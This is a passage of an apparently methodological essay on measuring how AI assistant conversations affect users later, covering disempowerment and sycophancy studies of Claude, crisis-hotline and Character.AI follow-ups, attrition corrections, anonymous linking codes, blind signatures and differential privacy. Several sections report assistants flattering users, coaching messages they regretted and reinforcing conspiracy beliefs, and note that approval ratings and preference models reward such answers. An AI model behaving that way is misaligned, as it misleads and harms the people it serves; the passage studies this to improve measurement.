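Another concern is that Anthropic's models were judging Anthropic's product. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a later pilot with outside groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Each group chose its own questions and analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and Anthropic released the aggregate data. This kind of access lets outsiders check a company's reading of its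 transcripts, but it doesn't provide outcomes that are missing from the transcripts.

### Users who report what happened next

In unlinked transcripts, the only direct evidence of what happened later comes from users who return to a conversation and report it. Sharma and colleagues found signs of what they call actualised action distortion in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270. In one group of about 50, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it at once and felt that the words were not their own. Some reported that the other person had blocked or rejected them.

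Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief were more common (the 0.048% reported earlier). In a group of about 50 such conversations, users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret. The researchers found no actualised distortion of value judgement in this sample, but someone whose sense of right and wrong has shifted may not notice for years.

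These reports come from people who chose to return, so they can make outcomes look worse or better than they were. Bad outcomes may be overrepresented because users whose messages went badly return for help with the reply, while those whose messages went well have no further question. The reports may also miss bad outcomes if users who blame the assistant stop using it, and include more good ones if satisfied users return to say thank you.

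Suppose 1,000 people send a message that an AI assistant drafted, and it goes well for 700 and badly for 300. If 2% of the first group and 10% of the second report back, the transcripts contain 14 good reports and 30 bad ones, so 68% of the reports are bad. If instead 10% of the first group and 2% of the second report back, there are 70 good reports and 6 bad ones, so only 8% are bad. The true rate of bad outcomes is 30% in both cases. The study doesn't provide even the share of reports that are bad, because its classifiers covered signs of harm but not users who came back pleased.

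The reports also have to appear in the same conversation. If the woman opens a new chat a week later and writes that she regrets leaving, an analyst who sees only single transcripts can't connect this to the earlier advice. Even a report in the same conversation doesn't show what would have happened without the advice, because her partner might have ended the relationship that month anyway. Such reports can show that certain kinds of harm occur, and give researchers specific questions to ask when they contact users later.

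The classifiers for actual harm were tested less rigorously than those for potential harm. Because cases of actual harm are so rare, the researchers adjusted the prompts until the model's labels matched their own on a handful of known examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many obviously wrong hits when they searched the larger dataset. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't provide a measured error rate.

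### Approval as a measure

Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than conversations in general, though one might expect users to dislike such conversations if they were bad for people. The pattern held for all three kinds of potential and across subjects.

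Conversations in which users had adopted a false belief also had above-average approval ratings, while those with signs of actualised action distortion were rated well below average. The low ratings are not surprising, since conversations were often placed in this category because the user expressed regret. Approval fell only when users knew that something had gone wrong.

The comparison is limited because only some users rate conversations, and each rating applied to the whole conversation, which may have been useful in other ways. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. People may also like handing over decisions, and some of them may be right to, since potential harm does not always occur. Still, the result is strong evidence against using satisfaction alone to measure long-run benefit. A surrogate would have to capture the assistant's whole effect on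 the later outcome, and a rating cannot reflect consequences the user has yet to notice.

Companies train assistants partly with preference models, which learn to predict which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues used Claude to help write 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer. They generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and selected the one that a standard preference model scored highest. This did not much change the share of disempowering answers. The preference model did not reward such answers as consistently as users' ratings might suggest, but it did not reliably penalize them either.

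### The rise during 2025

The researchers also looked for a trend in a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10% of conversations. Signs of actual disempowerment rose in the summer and then fell towards the end of the period.

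A change in subject matter explains at most part of this increase. Personal subjects became more common, but the rates also rose within the highest-risk subjects. The sharp increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it unfolded over several months. If a new model had caused the whole change, the rates should have jumped suddenly.

Users may also have changed. Signs of vulnerability increased substantially. This could mean that people were in worse trouble, that they had become more willing to talk about it, or that different people were giving feedback. Sharma and colleagues think the first explanation is unlikely, because they would not expect vulnerability in the population to follow such a clear trend.

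The third explanation requires no change in what users experience. Suppose 1,000 people rate a conversation in one month, 600 of them to complain about simple mistakes, and 20 of the 1,000 conversations show disempowerment potential, a rate of 2%. If a better model then halves the complaints about mistakes and everything else stays the same, there are 700 ratings, still with 20 such conversations, and the rate rises to 2.9%.

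Rated conversations differ from ordinary ones. The small screening model let through 22% of the 5,000 rated conversations in its test and 7% of the ordinary conversations from December 2025. A change in who gives feedback could therefore move the trend considerably. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any single cause, and the data do not support doing so.

Anthropic's guidance study used a classifier to detect sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. The classifier found it in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's first answer, compared with 9% when they did not. Researchers can separate the model's part in this from the users' by replaying old conversations.

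Anthropic then took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, gave the opening part to newer models, and had them write the next reply. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. Both models continued the same conversations, so a change in who uses Claude cannot explain the difference. But these conversations were not typical, and a new model might do somewhat better on them simply because they were chosen for earlier models' failures. The method also measures only the assistant's next reply, not what the user would have written back or done afterward.

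### Mood and completed tasks

Transcripts also contain possible signs of benefit, such as an improvement in mood. A classifier can score the feeling expressed in a user's first and last messages, for instance from −1 for despair to 1 for delight. If the woman's first message scores −0.6 and her last scores −0.1, her mood has risen by 0.5 on this scale.

Part of that rise would probably have happened anyway. People often turn to an assistant when they feel especially bad, and many would feel somewhat better forty minutes later whatever they did. The last message may also be positive more out of politeness than relief. Users who close the window in anger leave no final message to count, so the average is higher than it should be.

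A larger difficulty is that some harmful conversations also make people feel better. Many of the users who had come to believe in conspiracies thanked Claude and said that everything now made sense. A mood score would record these conversations as successes. Frank advice can help people while making them feel worse. Users pushed back in 21% of the relationship conversations in Anthropic's guidance study, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. If the woman hears that her account of her partner may be one-sided, she may leave in a worse mood but make a better decision.

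Task completion has a similar weakness, because even a more reliable label than Copilot's would not show whether the task was worth completing. Suppose the woman asks for a message to her partner, gets one, and replies that it is perfect and she will send it. A classifier for task completion would count this as a success, but Sharma and colleagues list almost the same replies among the signs that users are handing over decisions about their own lives.

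Task completion is informative when the task has a clear result and little else depends on it, such as writing a spreadsheet formula. A mood score can show that people in distress feel calmer at the end of a conversation, which has some value even if the calm lasts only an hour. For decisions with consequences months away, both measures need to be combined with a later measurement from the same people.

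Transcripts occasionally show what other help a user had, which neither of these measures does. In the guidance study, some users told Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. For them, even weak advice might have been better than what they would otherwise have had. A classifier could record such statements so that researchers could report signs of harm and benefit separately for people with and without other help.

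## Contacting a sample of users again

Six months after a conversation with an AI assistant, the user is best placed to say how things turned out, so researchers have to contact them again and ask. Researchers need a sample of users they can follow over time, and they have to deal with attrition, the loss of people from the sample between one measurement and the next.

### Invitation, consent and the contact route

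A company's software could pick sessions at random, for instance one in 2,000, and invite the user to fill out a questionnaire when the conversation seems to be over. Sessions picked this way over-represent heavy users, so the first questionnaire should ask how often people use the assistant. It should also ask how they are doing now, because a later answer alone can't show whether anything has changed. Users who agree to further contact leave an email address or a phone number.

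The company should keep participants' contact details apart from their conversations. Its software can give each participant a random study number and write it into two files, one with the participant's address and the other with the questionnaire answers and perhaps a coarse label for the conversation, such as "relationship advice, severe distress". If an outside organisation keeps the address file, the people who read the answers don't know whose they are, and the people who send the messages don't know what the conversation was about. The follow-up message must also not reveal the topic. If a woman still lives with her partner and he opens an email about "your conversation on leaving him", the study could put her in danger.

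Crisis helplines have used a similar procedure for years with callers they may never hear from again. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, followed up suicidal callers to 12 centres in the United States. On selected shifts, counsellors asked at the end of each call whether researchers could phone the caller later. Of 1,169 callers, 900 (77%) agreed. The researchers randomly selected 642 of them and later excluded 22 as ineligible, mostly because they denied having been suicidal during the call. Of the other 620, 437 (70.5%) completed an interview, 141 could not be reached and 42 declined. Interviewers went through the full consent script only when they phoned, on average 13 days after the call, so callers did not have to decide whether to join a study during a crisis.

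The researchers chose at random which 642 of the 900 callers to try to reach, so that step could not bias the results, but every other step could. Counsellors did not ask callers who needed emergency services about follow-up contact, which left out some of the people in most danger. Callers who found the conversation useless may have been less willing to hear from the study again. About 54% of those asked were both willing and reachable (the product of the two response rates, 0.77 × 0.705). Nearly 98% of the people interviewed said that the call had helped them, but nobody knows what the callers who were not interviewed would have said.

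An AI company would probably lose more people at the invitation stage than a counselling service would. A user who closes the window in anger never sees an invitation shown at the end of the conversation, and one who has just copied a finished spreadsheet formula has little reason to read it. An invitation on a screen is also easier to ignore than a question from a counsellor who has just spent half an hour listening.

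### Callers who were lost

*Hotline Evaluation and Linkage Project Category II* (Kalafat, Gould and Munfakh, 2005) summarises an earlier evaluation of eight American crisis centres. Between March 2003 and July 2004, counsellors asked 1,085 suicidal callers about their intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain, near the beginning of the call and again at the end. Evaluators from outside the centres phoned those who agreed, usually two to three weeks later, and repeated the questions. They reached 380 of the 1,085 callers, or 35%.

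The callers who took part in the follow-up had been at lower risk of suicide than those who did not. Men made up 39% of the suicidal callers at the start and 30% of those followed. The sample was already selective at the first measurement, because counsellors assessed only 52% of all eligible callers, including those who phoned about other crises. About a quarter of the missed callers were not assessed because they were at high risk of suicide, another quarter because they refused or hung up, and about a third because the lines were too busy.

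Among the 380 callers who were followed up, 43% had thought about suicide since the call and 2.9%, or 11 people, had attempted it. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) reports that intent to die at the end of the call was the strongest predictor of later suicidality. The callers lost to follow-up were at higher risk, so both figures are probably too low for the full group of 1,085.

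The callers' hopelessness and psychological pain fell during the call and kept falling afterwards. The 2005 summary reports the same for intent to die, but Gould and colleagues write that it did not continue to diminish after the call. A change in who was in the sample can't explain these falls if researchers compare each of the 380 people's answers with that person's earlier ones. However, as with mood within a conversation, part of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Kalafat and colleagues had no control group and acknowledge that the calls may not have caused the improvement.

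Follow-up interviews can correct a researcher's picture of the original conversation as well as supply the outcome. The evaluators also reached 801 of 1,617 callers who had phoned about other crises. Of these, 94 had thought about suicide since the call, and 52 of the 94 said they were already having such thoughts when they phoned. Seventeen of the 52 had not told the counsellor, so a classifier run on the transcripts of those calls might have flagged nothing.

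Better follow-up loses fewer users, but those lost may still differ from those reached. A Chinese hotline study, *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*, reached 1,656 of 2,000 callers at least once over 12 months. The 344 it never reached were more likely to have reported high suicide intent at the start of their hotline call. In *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020) reviewed 33 studies and judged 80% to be at high risk of bias. Many had excluded the callers at greatest risk or had been inconsistent in asking callers to take part, and studies of later outcomes also lost participants.

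Contacting people again may also change how they are doing. Gould and colleagues cite an evaluation in which counsellors phoned suicidal callers to offer further support, and 80% of those interviewed believed the calls had stopped them from killing themselves. A research interview offers less, but a lonely person may still benefit from it. Researchers also have to act when they learn that someone is in danger. In the 2025 study, interviewers reconnected callers who had current suicide plans with the crisis centre. A followed sample may therefore do slightly better than users nobody contacts.

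### A year with Character.AI

On Character.AI, people talk to chatbots that play characters such as friends, romantic partners or mentors. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 of its users in the United States and questioned 439 of them (37.1%) again after an average of 362.5 days. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies, and collected no identifying information.

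This arrangement protected participants' privacy, but it also caused most of the attrition. By the time of the follow-up, 59.54% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, so the researchers could not contact them. These were about 704 of the 743 people lost. Of the roughly 478 who could still be contacted, 439 (about 92%) answered. The study would probably have kept far more people if participants had given an independent organisation another way to contact them.

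The strongest predictor of whether people returned was the number of tasks they had previously completed to clients' satisfaction on Prolific. People one standard deviation above average on this measure had about twice the odds of returning. The odds were 37% lower for each standard deviation increase in the intensity of chatbot use, and 27% lower for each standard deviation increase in well-being. The study therefore tended to lose heavier users and happier people, whereas the helplines lost callers who were worse off, so researchers can't assume that attrition always makes outcomes look too good.

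Attrition also affects simple averages. Average agreement with the statement "I am satisfied with my life" fell from 4.99 out of 7 at the start to 4.41 a year later. The first figure covers all 1,182 participants and the second only the 439 who returned, so part of the fall is probably due to the change in who answered. Single people, for example, made up 41% of the original sample and 52% of those who returned. Zhang and colleagues could link each person's two sets of answers, which let them allow for how people had been doing at the start.

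Of the 439 people, 108 had stopped using the chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their relationship with the chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who had used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still be doing so a year later. They also tended to use them more for companionship and to confide in them more.

People who used chatbots more intensively at follow-up had slightly lower well-being, by 0.08 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation of intensity, after adjusting for well-being and intensity at the start. They also spent less time with other people in person, which was itself associated with lower well-being. Once the researchers adjusted for in-person contact, the remaining link between intensity and well-being was small enough to be due to chance. They interpret this as displacement, in which chatbots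 take up time that people would otherwise spend with each other, and the lost contact makes them less happy.

The results fit this explanation, but they also fit the reverse. The researchers measured in-person contact only at follow-up, in the same questionnaire as current chatbot use and well-being. Someone who lost her friends during the year may have become unhappy and then turned to a chatbot. To test whether timing mattered, the researchers replaced use at follow-up with mixtures of use at the start and at follow-up. The association with well-being stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to earlier use, as one would also expect if unhappiness leads to use. The study had no comparison group without chatbots. It is therefore good evidence that people who still use companion chatbots heavily after a year are doing slightly worse than others, but much weaker evidence that the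 chatbots are the cause.

### Weights and the Heckman correction

Researchers can adjust for some of the differences between people who answer and people who don't. The simplest method gives each answer a weight:

weight = 1 / (chance of selection × chance of answering)

Researchers set each person's chance of selection, but they have to estimate the chance of answering from what they know about everyone at the start. Suppose 1,000 people join a study, half of them in severe distress. A year later, 100 of the distressed people and 400 of the others answer. In each group, 40 people report that the assistant harmed them, so the unweighted share is 80/500, or 16%. Because one in five distressed people and four in five of the others answered, each distressed person's answer should count as 5 people and each of the others' answers as 1.25. The weighted share is (40 × 5 + 40 × 1.25)/1,000, or 25%.

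This works only if the distressed people who answered resemble the distressed people who did not. The Heckman correction that Zhang and colleagues used, named after the economist James Heckman, tries to allow for differences that nobody measured. It begins with a model of each participant's chance of returning, based on well-being, chatbot use, age, Prolific history and other facts from the first survey. The model expresses this chance as Φ(z), the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a score z. From the score the researchers calculate

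λ = φ(z) / Φ(z)

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The value of λ is 0.35 for someone who had an 80% chance of returning and 1.40 for someone who had a 20% chance. A person who returned despite a low chance presumably had some reason to do so that the model missed. If such hidden reasons are related to well-being, returning participants with a high λ will be happier or unhappier than the other facts about them would predict. Including λ in the analysis of well-being is meant to remove this difference.

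The correction assumes that the unmeasured influences on returning and on well-being follow a joint normal distribution. In practice it also needs a variable that affects whether people return but does not directly affect their well-being. Otherwise λ adds little to what is already in the analysis. A person's record of approved tasks on Prolific could serve this purpose, since it strongly predicted who returned and the researchers left it out of their well-being equations. But people who do many small paid tasks online may be out of work or alone for much of the day, and either could directly affect their well-being.

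Later well-being had almost no association with λ. This is reassuring if the assumptions hold, but the 439 returned questionnaires can't show whether they do. Perhaps some people left Prolific because they had become too depressed to fill in surveys, and others because they had found a good job. The researchers acknowledge that the correction can't eliminate bias from factors they did not observe.

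### Worst-case bounds and a second attempt

Researchers can also calculate how far the missing people could change a result without assuming anything about them. Write r for the share of participants who answer and h for the share of those answers that report harm. If none of the missing people were harmed, the true share is rh. If all of them were, it is rh + (1 − r). Hence

rh ≤ true share ≤ rh + (1 − r)

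Suppose that 37.1% of participants answer, as in the Character.AI study, and that 30% of those who answer report harm. The lower limit on the share of all participants harmed is 0.371 × 0.30, or 11%, which assumes that none of the missing participants were harmed. The upper limit adds the missing 62.9%, for a total of 74%, which assumes that all of them were. The gap between the limits equals the share of participants who are missing, so recruiting ten times as many would not narrow it if the response rate stayed the same.

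The same calculation for the helpline studies shows when the limits are useful.

| Study | Share reached | Result among those reached | Limits for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalafat and colleagues | 35% | 2.9% attempted suicide | 1% to 66% |
| *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* | 83% | 16.8% acted on suicidal thoughts | 14% to 31% |
| Gould and colleagues | 54% | 98% said the call helped | 53% to 99% |

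With 65% of callers missing, we can learn almost nothing from the limits about an outcome as rare as a suicide attempt. The limits for the Chinese hotline are much closer together, but too narrow, because the researchers observed each person they reached for only about five months on average. In the 2025 study, even if every missing caller had found the call useless, more than half of those asked would still have found it helpful, though they could have been wrong about that.

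Trying again to reach people who did not answer can considerably narrow the limits on the share of users harmed, if researchers choose at random whom to pursue. Suppose a study starts with 1,000 people, and 371 answer a year later, 111 of whom report harm. The researchers pick 100 of the 629 who did not answer, phone them repeatedly and offer more money, and 80 of them answer. If 32 of the 80 report harm, then between 32% and 52% of the 100 were harmed, depending on the 20 who never answered. Because the 100 were chosen at random, the same range applies to all 629, apart from sampling error. The lower limit for all participants is then 0.111 + 0.629 × 0.32, or 31%, and the upper limit is 0.111 + 0.629 × 0.52, or 44%.

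The range has shrunk from 63 percentage points to 13. Sampling error adds about 6 points at each end because the sample is only 100 people, so a cautious range would be 25% to 50%. If the researchers had instead sent a reminder to all 629 and received answers from the 80 people who were easiest to reach, the range would still be 55 points wide, because they would have learned nothing about the 549 who didn't reply.

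The second attempt also indicates how the missing people differ. In this example, 40% of those who answered late reported harm, compared with 30% of those who answered at once. An analyst who treated the original answers as typical would have underestimated how common reported harm was. But researchers can try again only if they can still reach people, and the Character.AI study had no way to reach most of those it lost.

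### Answers joined to usage records

A provider that can link an account's sessions does not need to ask users what they did. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, compared a random sample of people who talked to ChatGPT aloud in its Advanced Voice Mode with "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. In November 2024, a pop-up invited users in both groups to answer 11 multiple-choice questions, and 4,076 people did. OpenAI had at first offered the voice mode only on mobile devices, but the pop-up appeared only on the ChatGPT website, so people who used ChatGPT only on their phones never saw it.

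OpenAI linked the survey answers to each user's internal identifier. Automatic classifiers then labelled the conversations for emotional signs, such as affection towards the chatbot or a search for comfort, so the researchers could use the labels without reading the text. They could compare answers with conversations for about 400 people who had completed the survey and held more than 80% of their conversations in English. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend showed more of these signs. This agreement supported both the survey and the classifiers, and the researchers could check it only because the answers were linked to the conversations.

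Phang and colleagues also used the identifier to count people instead of conversations. Among about 6,000 power users, most showed a given sign of emotional use rarely or never, while a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations. If the conversations had not been linked to users, a modest overall rate could equally well have come from a little emotional use by everyone.

The researchers also measured how individual power users changed over time. For each one with at least 14 active days, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that showed an emotional sign. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small group of users showed these signs increasingly often. Some lines may have sloped downwards because people entered the power-user group on a day of exceptionally heavy use and later returned to their usual habits. The researchers could not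 tell whether the model's behaviour or something in users' lives caused the increases.

The link therefore provided a good record of exposure, at least within ChatGPT, but little information about outcomes. The researchers ran the survey only once, so it can't show whether anyone's loneliness changed. Their only repeated measurements came from a separate four-week trial. OpenAI could have shown the same questions to the same accounts a year later with little effort, but that would still have missed everyone who had stopped using ChatGPT, unless the company also emailed them.

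## Linking a person's answers without knowing who they are

OpenAI could join survey answers to usage records because it knew which account each respondent had. A study that gives people random numbers keeps their names from the analysts, but someone still holds the file that matches names to numbers. The woman who asked about leaving her partner might refuse both arrangements. Researchers can still learn how her life has changed if she can show that two answers came from the same person without revealing who she is.

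### Codes that respondents make themselves

In the simplest technique, respondents build a code from unchanging facts about themselves that they will remember. *Challenges in Assigning Panel Data With Cryptographic Self-generated Codes* (Beckord, 2024) describes its use in a German study that surveyed young people from Duisburg 13 times between 2002 and 2019 about crimes they had committed. In most of these surveys, respondents gave the first letters of their father's, mother's and own first names, the day of the month on which they were born, and the last letters of their hair and eye colour. Someone called Anna, born on the 14th to Peter and Ruth, with brown hair and blue eyes, would write PRA14NE each time. Researchers can tell that questionnaires with the same code probably came from the same person, but the code doesn't give them her name.

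A code is useful only if few people share it. With N respondents and K equally likely codes, the chance that nobody else has a given person's code is about e^(−N/K). If K is 100,000, the chance is 97% among 3,000 respondents and practically zero among a million. Short codes therefore suit a sample followed over time, but not the whole user base of a popular assistant. Real codes are shared more often than the formula predicts, because some answers, such as brown hair, are common. In the German study's first year, when the code had five parts, 324 codes occurred twice. Adding a sixth part reduced this to 32.

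People also make mistakes, or describe their hair differently from one year to the next. The German researchers first paired questionnaires with identical codes, then allowed one, two and three differences, and compared the handwriting in every pair. These were the results for the surveys of 2007 and 2008:

| Parts of the code that differed | Pairs compared | Same handwriting | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
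| None | 1,987 | 1,849 | 93% |
| One | 786 | 628 | 80% |
| Two | 1,328 | 193 | 15% |
| Three | 306 | 28 | 9% |

Identical codes linked 60% of the 3,086 people who answered in 2008, and allowing one difference raised this to 80%. Most pairs whose codes differed in more than one place were different people. Researchers using an online questionnaire have no handwriting to compare, so they would have to allow only about one difference and accept some wrong links. *Matching Anonymous Pre-Posttests Using Subject-Generated Information* measured how often links are wrong, using a separate anonymous sticker given to each of 745 students as a check. The codes linked 75.2% of the pairs correctly and 2.7% wrongly, and left 22.1% unlinked.

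Self-generated codes link fewer people when surveys are further apart. *Self-generated identification codes for anonymous collection of longitudinal questionnaire data* (1984) reports that codes linked 92% of school students after a month and 78% after a year, and that the linked students resembled the whole group on a wide range of measures. *Using self-generated identification codes to match anonymous longitudinal data* (Choi, Andres and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Hong Kong study of sexual health education linked 49% after a year with exactly matching codes and another 24% with partly matching ones.

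Codes built from names and birthdays can alarm respondents even when nobody could use the codes to identify them. Agley, Tidd and colleagues (2020), in *Developing and Validating a Novel Anonymous Method for Matching Longitudinal School-Based Data*, instead asked for details such as the name of a first pet, the colour of a backpack and the last two digits of a locker combination. They asked about a first pet rather than a favourite because a favourite can change. They linked 79% of the possible pairs after two weeks. A systematic review that they summarise judged self-generated codes probably the most effective way to link anonymous answers. Some codes have linked more than 90%, but those used several personal details. Nearly all this evidence comes from students who had time to fill in a form in class, so the codes may well link fewer answers from adults who use an AI assistant at home.

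### How failed matches bias results

Failed matches can bias results if they are not random. Grube, Morgan and Kearney (1989), in *Using Self-Generated Identification Codes to Match Questionnaires in Panel Studies*, surveyed Irish students twice, a month apart. Of those whose codes matched exactly, 17.8% had ever used drugs, compared with 23.0% of those whose codes had one difference and 29.3% of those without a match. Drug users may make more mistakes in their codes, but they may also miss more school. The researchers' estimate of absences implies that more than half of the unmatched students had missed the second survey. Lifetime drug use was 19% among all linked students, modestly below the 22% in the full sample.

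The German study shows that failed matches can also be related to a life event, in this case having children. In 2019, 1,004 of 2,697 respondents (37%) had children, but only 540 (32%) of the 1,670 whom the researchers had linked to earlier surveys did. The researchers had mostly compared each survey with the two before it, and when they went back to older surveys, they could link 2,282 respondents, of whom 823 (36%) had children. The patterns of offending, the study's main subject, barely changed, so researchers can't assume that checking one outcome for distortion from failed matches covers the rest.

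Unlike people who drop out, unlinked respondents still provide answers. Researchers can compare these with the linked answers and give more weight to linked respondents who resemble the people whose codes failed. However, they cannot measure how each unlinked person changed over time.

Wrong links cause a different error. Suppose 10% of people are dependent on an assistant in March, and exactly the same people are dependent in September. In the sticker test, 2.7 of every 77.9 links were wrong, or about 3.5%. If wrong links join people at random, the share who appear dependent at both dates is

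0.965 × 10% + 0.035 × (10% × 10%) = 9.7%

An analyst would conclude that about 3% of the dependent people had recovered and that an equal number of others had become dependent, although nobody had changed. The average for the whole group would still be right. Wrong links therefore mostly distort the answers to questions about who changed, which are the questions researchers wanted the codes for.

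Codes made of family facts also protect people better from strangers than from relatives. The woman's partner knows her birthday and her parents' names, and could rebuild her code if he obtained the file. In the Bond University survey described in *Reflections on the Development and Implementation of a University Student Health*, a data custodian replaced students' codes with new ones before the research team received the answers. The company that runs an assistant should preferably not host the questionnaire, because its servers could log the respondent's network address next to the code.

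### Tickets that prove eligibility

Unlike invented codes, cryptographic tickets can keep out people who were never in the study and stop one person from answering five times. At the end of a session, the user's browser generates a random number and disguises it. The service signs the disguised number, and the browser removes the disguise. Six months later, the browser presents the original number with its signature. The service can check that the signature is its own and that nobody has used the ticket before, but it can't tell which session the ticket came from. This technique, called a blind signature, also underlies Apple's single-use credentials. Privacy Pass, an Internet Engineering Task Force standard, specifies how browsers and websites can exchange such tickets.

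One version uses RSA, a common signature method. The service publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original, if one keeps only the remainder after dividing by n. The browser disguises a ticket m with a random number r by sending m × rᵉ. The service raises this to the power d, which gives mᵈ × r, and the browser divides by r to get the signature mᵈ.

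In a toy example with n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the ticket is 5 and the disguise is 2. The browser calculates 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder after division by 33, which is 7. The service calculates 7⁷ and returns the remainder, 28, which the browser divides by 2 to remove the disguise, leaving 14. When the user returns, the browser presents 5 and 14, and the service confirms that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5. The service cannot link this pair to the earlier 7 and 28, because almost any ticket could have produced the 7 with some disguise. Real systems use numbers more than 600 digits long.

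Such a ticket shows the service only that an eligible person has come back, not what she answered the first time. The answers from March and September are therefore still two unlinked sets, and the Fréchet bounds still apply to them. Matching the answers takes some extra design.

The service could sign tickets with a different key for each group it wants to compare, such as one for people who were severely distressed in March and another for everyone else. A ticket presented in September then shows which group its holder was in, so researchers can calculate what share of the distressed people who returned have recovered. But each additional key makes the groups smaller, and a service that secretly used a separate key for every user would have created an identifier. The keys should be few and public, so that outsiders can check that everyone in a group gets tickets signed with the same key.

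If researchers need to link each person's two sets of answers, the browser can create a random study number and send it with both questionnaires, along with a new ticket each time to prove eligibility. The number works like a self-generated code that nobody has to remember. The researchers then hold a series of answers from one unnamed person, and each further survey makes her easier to recognise from what she reports. Someone who gives her age, her region and the month she separated may not be hard to identify.

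Tickets and study numbers also have to stay stored on the device. A private browsing window deletes them when it closes, and people lose or replace their phones. If the people who are most careful to leave no traces also lose their tickets most often, the study will miss those people. Even with a ticket, someone who returns from the same network address may be recognisable unless a relay hides the address.

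### Records that stay on the device

The user's device can also do the matching. A phone could store its owner's satisfaction score in March, ask again in September, and report only whether the score had fallen by two points or more. The service would receive neither score nor any record of the owner's conversations. An experiment can store even less, such as a label for the product version the user received. This could work for people who run a model on their own laptop, if the software includes this feature and they agree to take part.

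A single "yes" can still expose someone, so the device can add noise before it sends the answer. In randomised response, which survey researchers have used for embarrassing questions since the 1960s, the device sends the true answer with probability q and the opposite answer otherwise. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the level of privacy. No message may be more than e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under the other, where e is about 2.718. A smaller ε means more privacy. The device meets this limit exactly if

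q = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1, a person whose satisfaction fell sends "yes" with probability q = 0.73. That is about 2.7 times the probability for anyone else, which is 0.27.

Suppose that satisfaction fell by two points or more for 3% of users. The service then receives "yes" from 0.03 × 0.731 + 0.97 × 0.269 = 28.3% of them. Nearly all of these answers are noise, but the service knows how much noise to expect and can subtract it. If y is the share of "yes" answers that it receives,

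estimated share = (y − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

Here that share is (0.283 − 0.269) / 0.462, or 3%. The service learns little about any one person. If the woman's phone sends "yes", the chance that her satisfaction fell by that much rises only from 3% to 7.8%.

The price is precision. With n respondents, the variance (the square of the typical error due to chance) is

y(1 − y) / (n(2q − 1)²)

which comes to 0.95/n in this example. If everyone answered directly, it would be 0.03 × 0.97 / n, or 0.029/n. Randomised response therefore needs about 33 times as many respondents for the same precision. With 10,000 direct answers, the 95% interval around 3% runs from about 2.7% to 3.3%. With 10,000 randomised ones it runs from 1.1% to 4.9%, and narrowing it to the direct interval would take about 326,000 people.

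Randomised response needs far fewer extra people when the outcome is common. It needs 4.7 times as many people as direct questioning for something that happens to half of all users, but more than 900 times as many for something that happens to 1 in 1,000. To measure that rarer rate with a typical error of a third of its size, researchers would need about 9,000 direct answers or 8.3 million randomised ones.

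Repeated reports also weaken privacy. If the device adds fresh noise to the same answer every month, the service can average the noise away, and twelve reports at ε = 1 guarantee no more privacy than one at ε = 12. The device should therefore compute the change in the user's answers first and send it only once. The user also has to trust software that the company probably wrote, so outsiders should be able to inspect it.

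### Summaries with a mathematical guarantee

Randomised response makes a total very noisy because each person adds noise separately. If a trusted party collects the true answers, it can add noise once, to the total. For a count of "yes" answers at ε = 1, this noise typically shifts the count by between one and two people. With 10,000 randomised responses, the noise alone typically shifts it by about 96. But the trusted party sees everyone's true answers, which randomised response avoids.

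Both methods are forms of differential privacy, a guarantee that published results would be almost as likely with any one record left out. Recent systems extend it to written summaries of conversations. In *Urania* (2025), a language model extracts keywords from each conversation, and an algorithm groups similar conversations while adding random noise. The system releases only keywords common enough to pass a noisy threshold, and a model writes each group's description from those keywords alone. The guarantee holds even if a model fails to remove a name, whereas Anthropic's Clio depends partly on models to spot private details. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) used Urania to study how people create and edit images with Google's models, because Google's analysts could not look at the images or the conversations. In that study, evaluators preferred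 Urania's summaries to ones made without the guarantee, so the privacy protection did not seem to make them less useful.

*CALLIOPE* (2026) simplifies the procedure. A model proposes topics from a list of the most frequent keywords, then assigns a short summary of each conversation to one of them. The privacy guarantee covers adding or removing a single document, which here is a conversation, not a person. If each conversation is protected at ε = 1, someone with 30 conversations is protected only at ε = 30, which is practically no protection. A company can fix this by limiting how many conversations each person contributes, but that requires an identifier.

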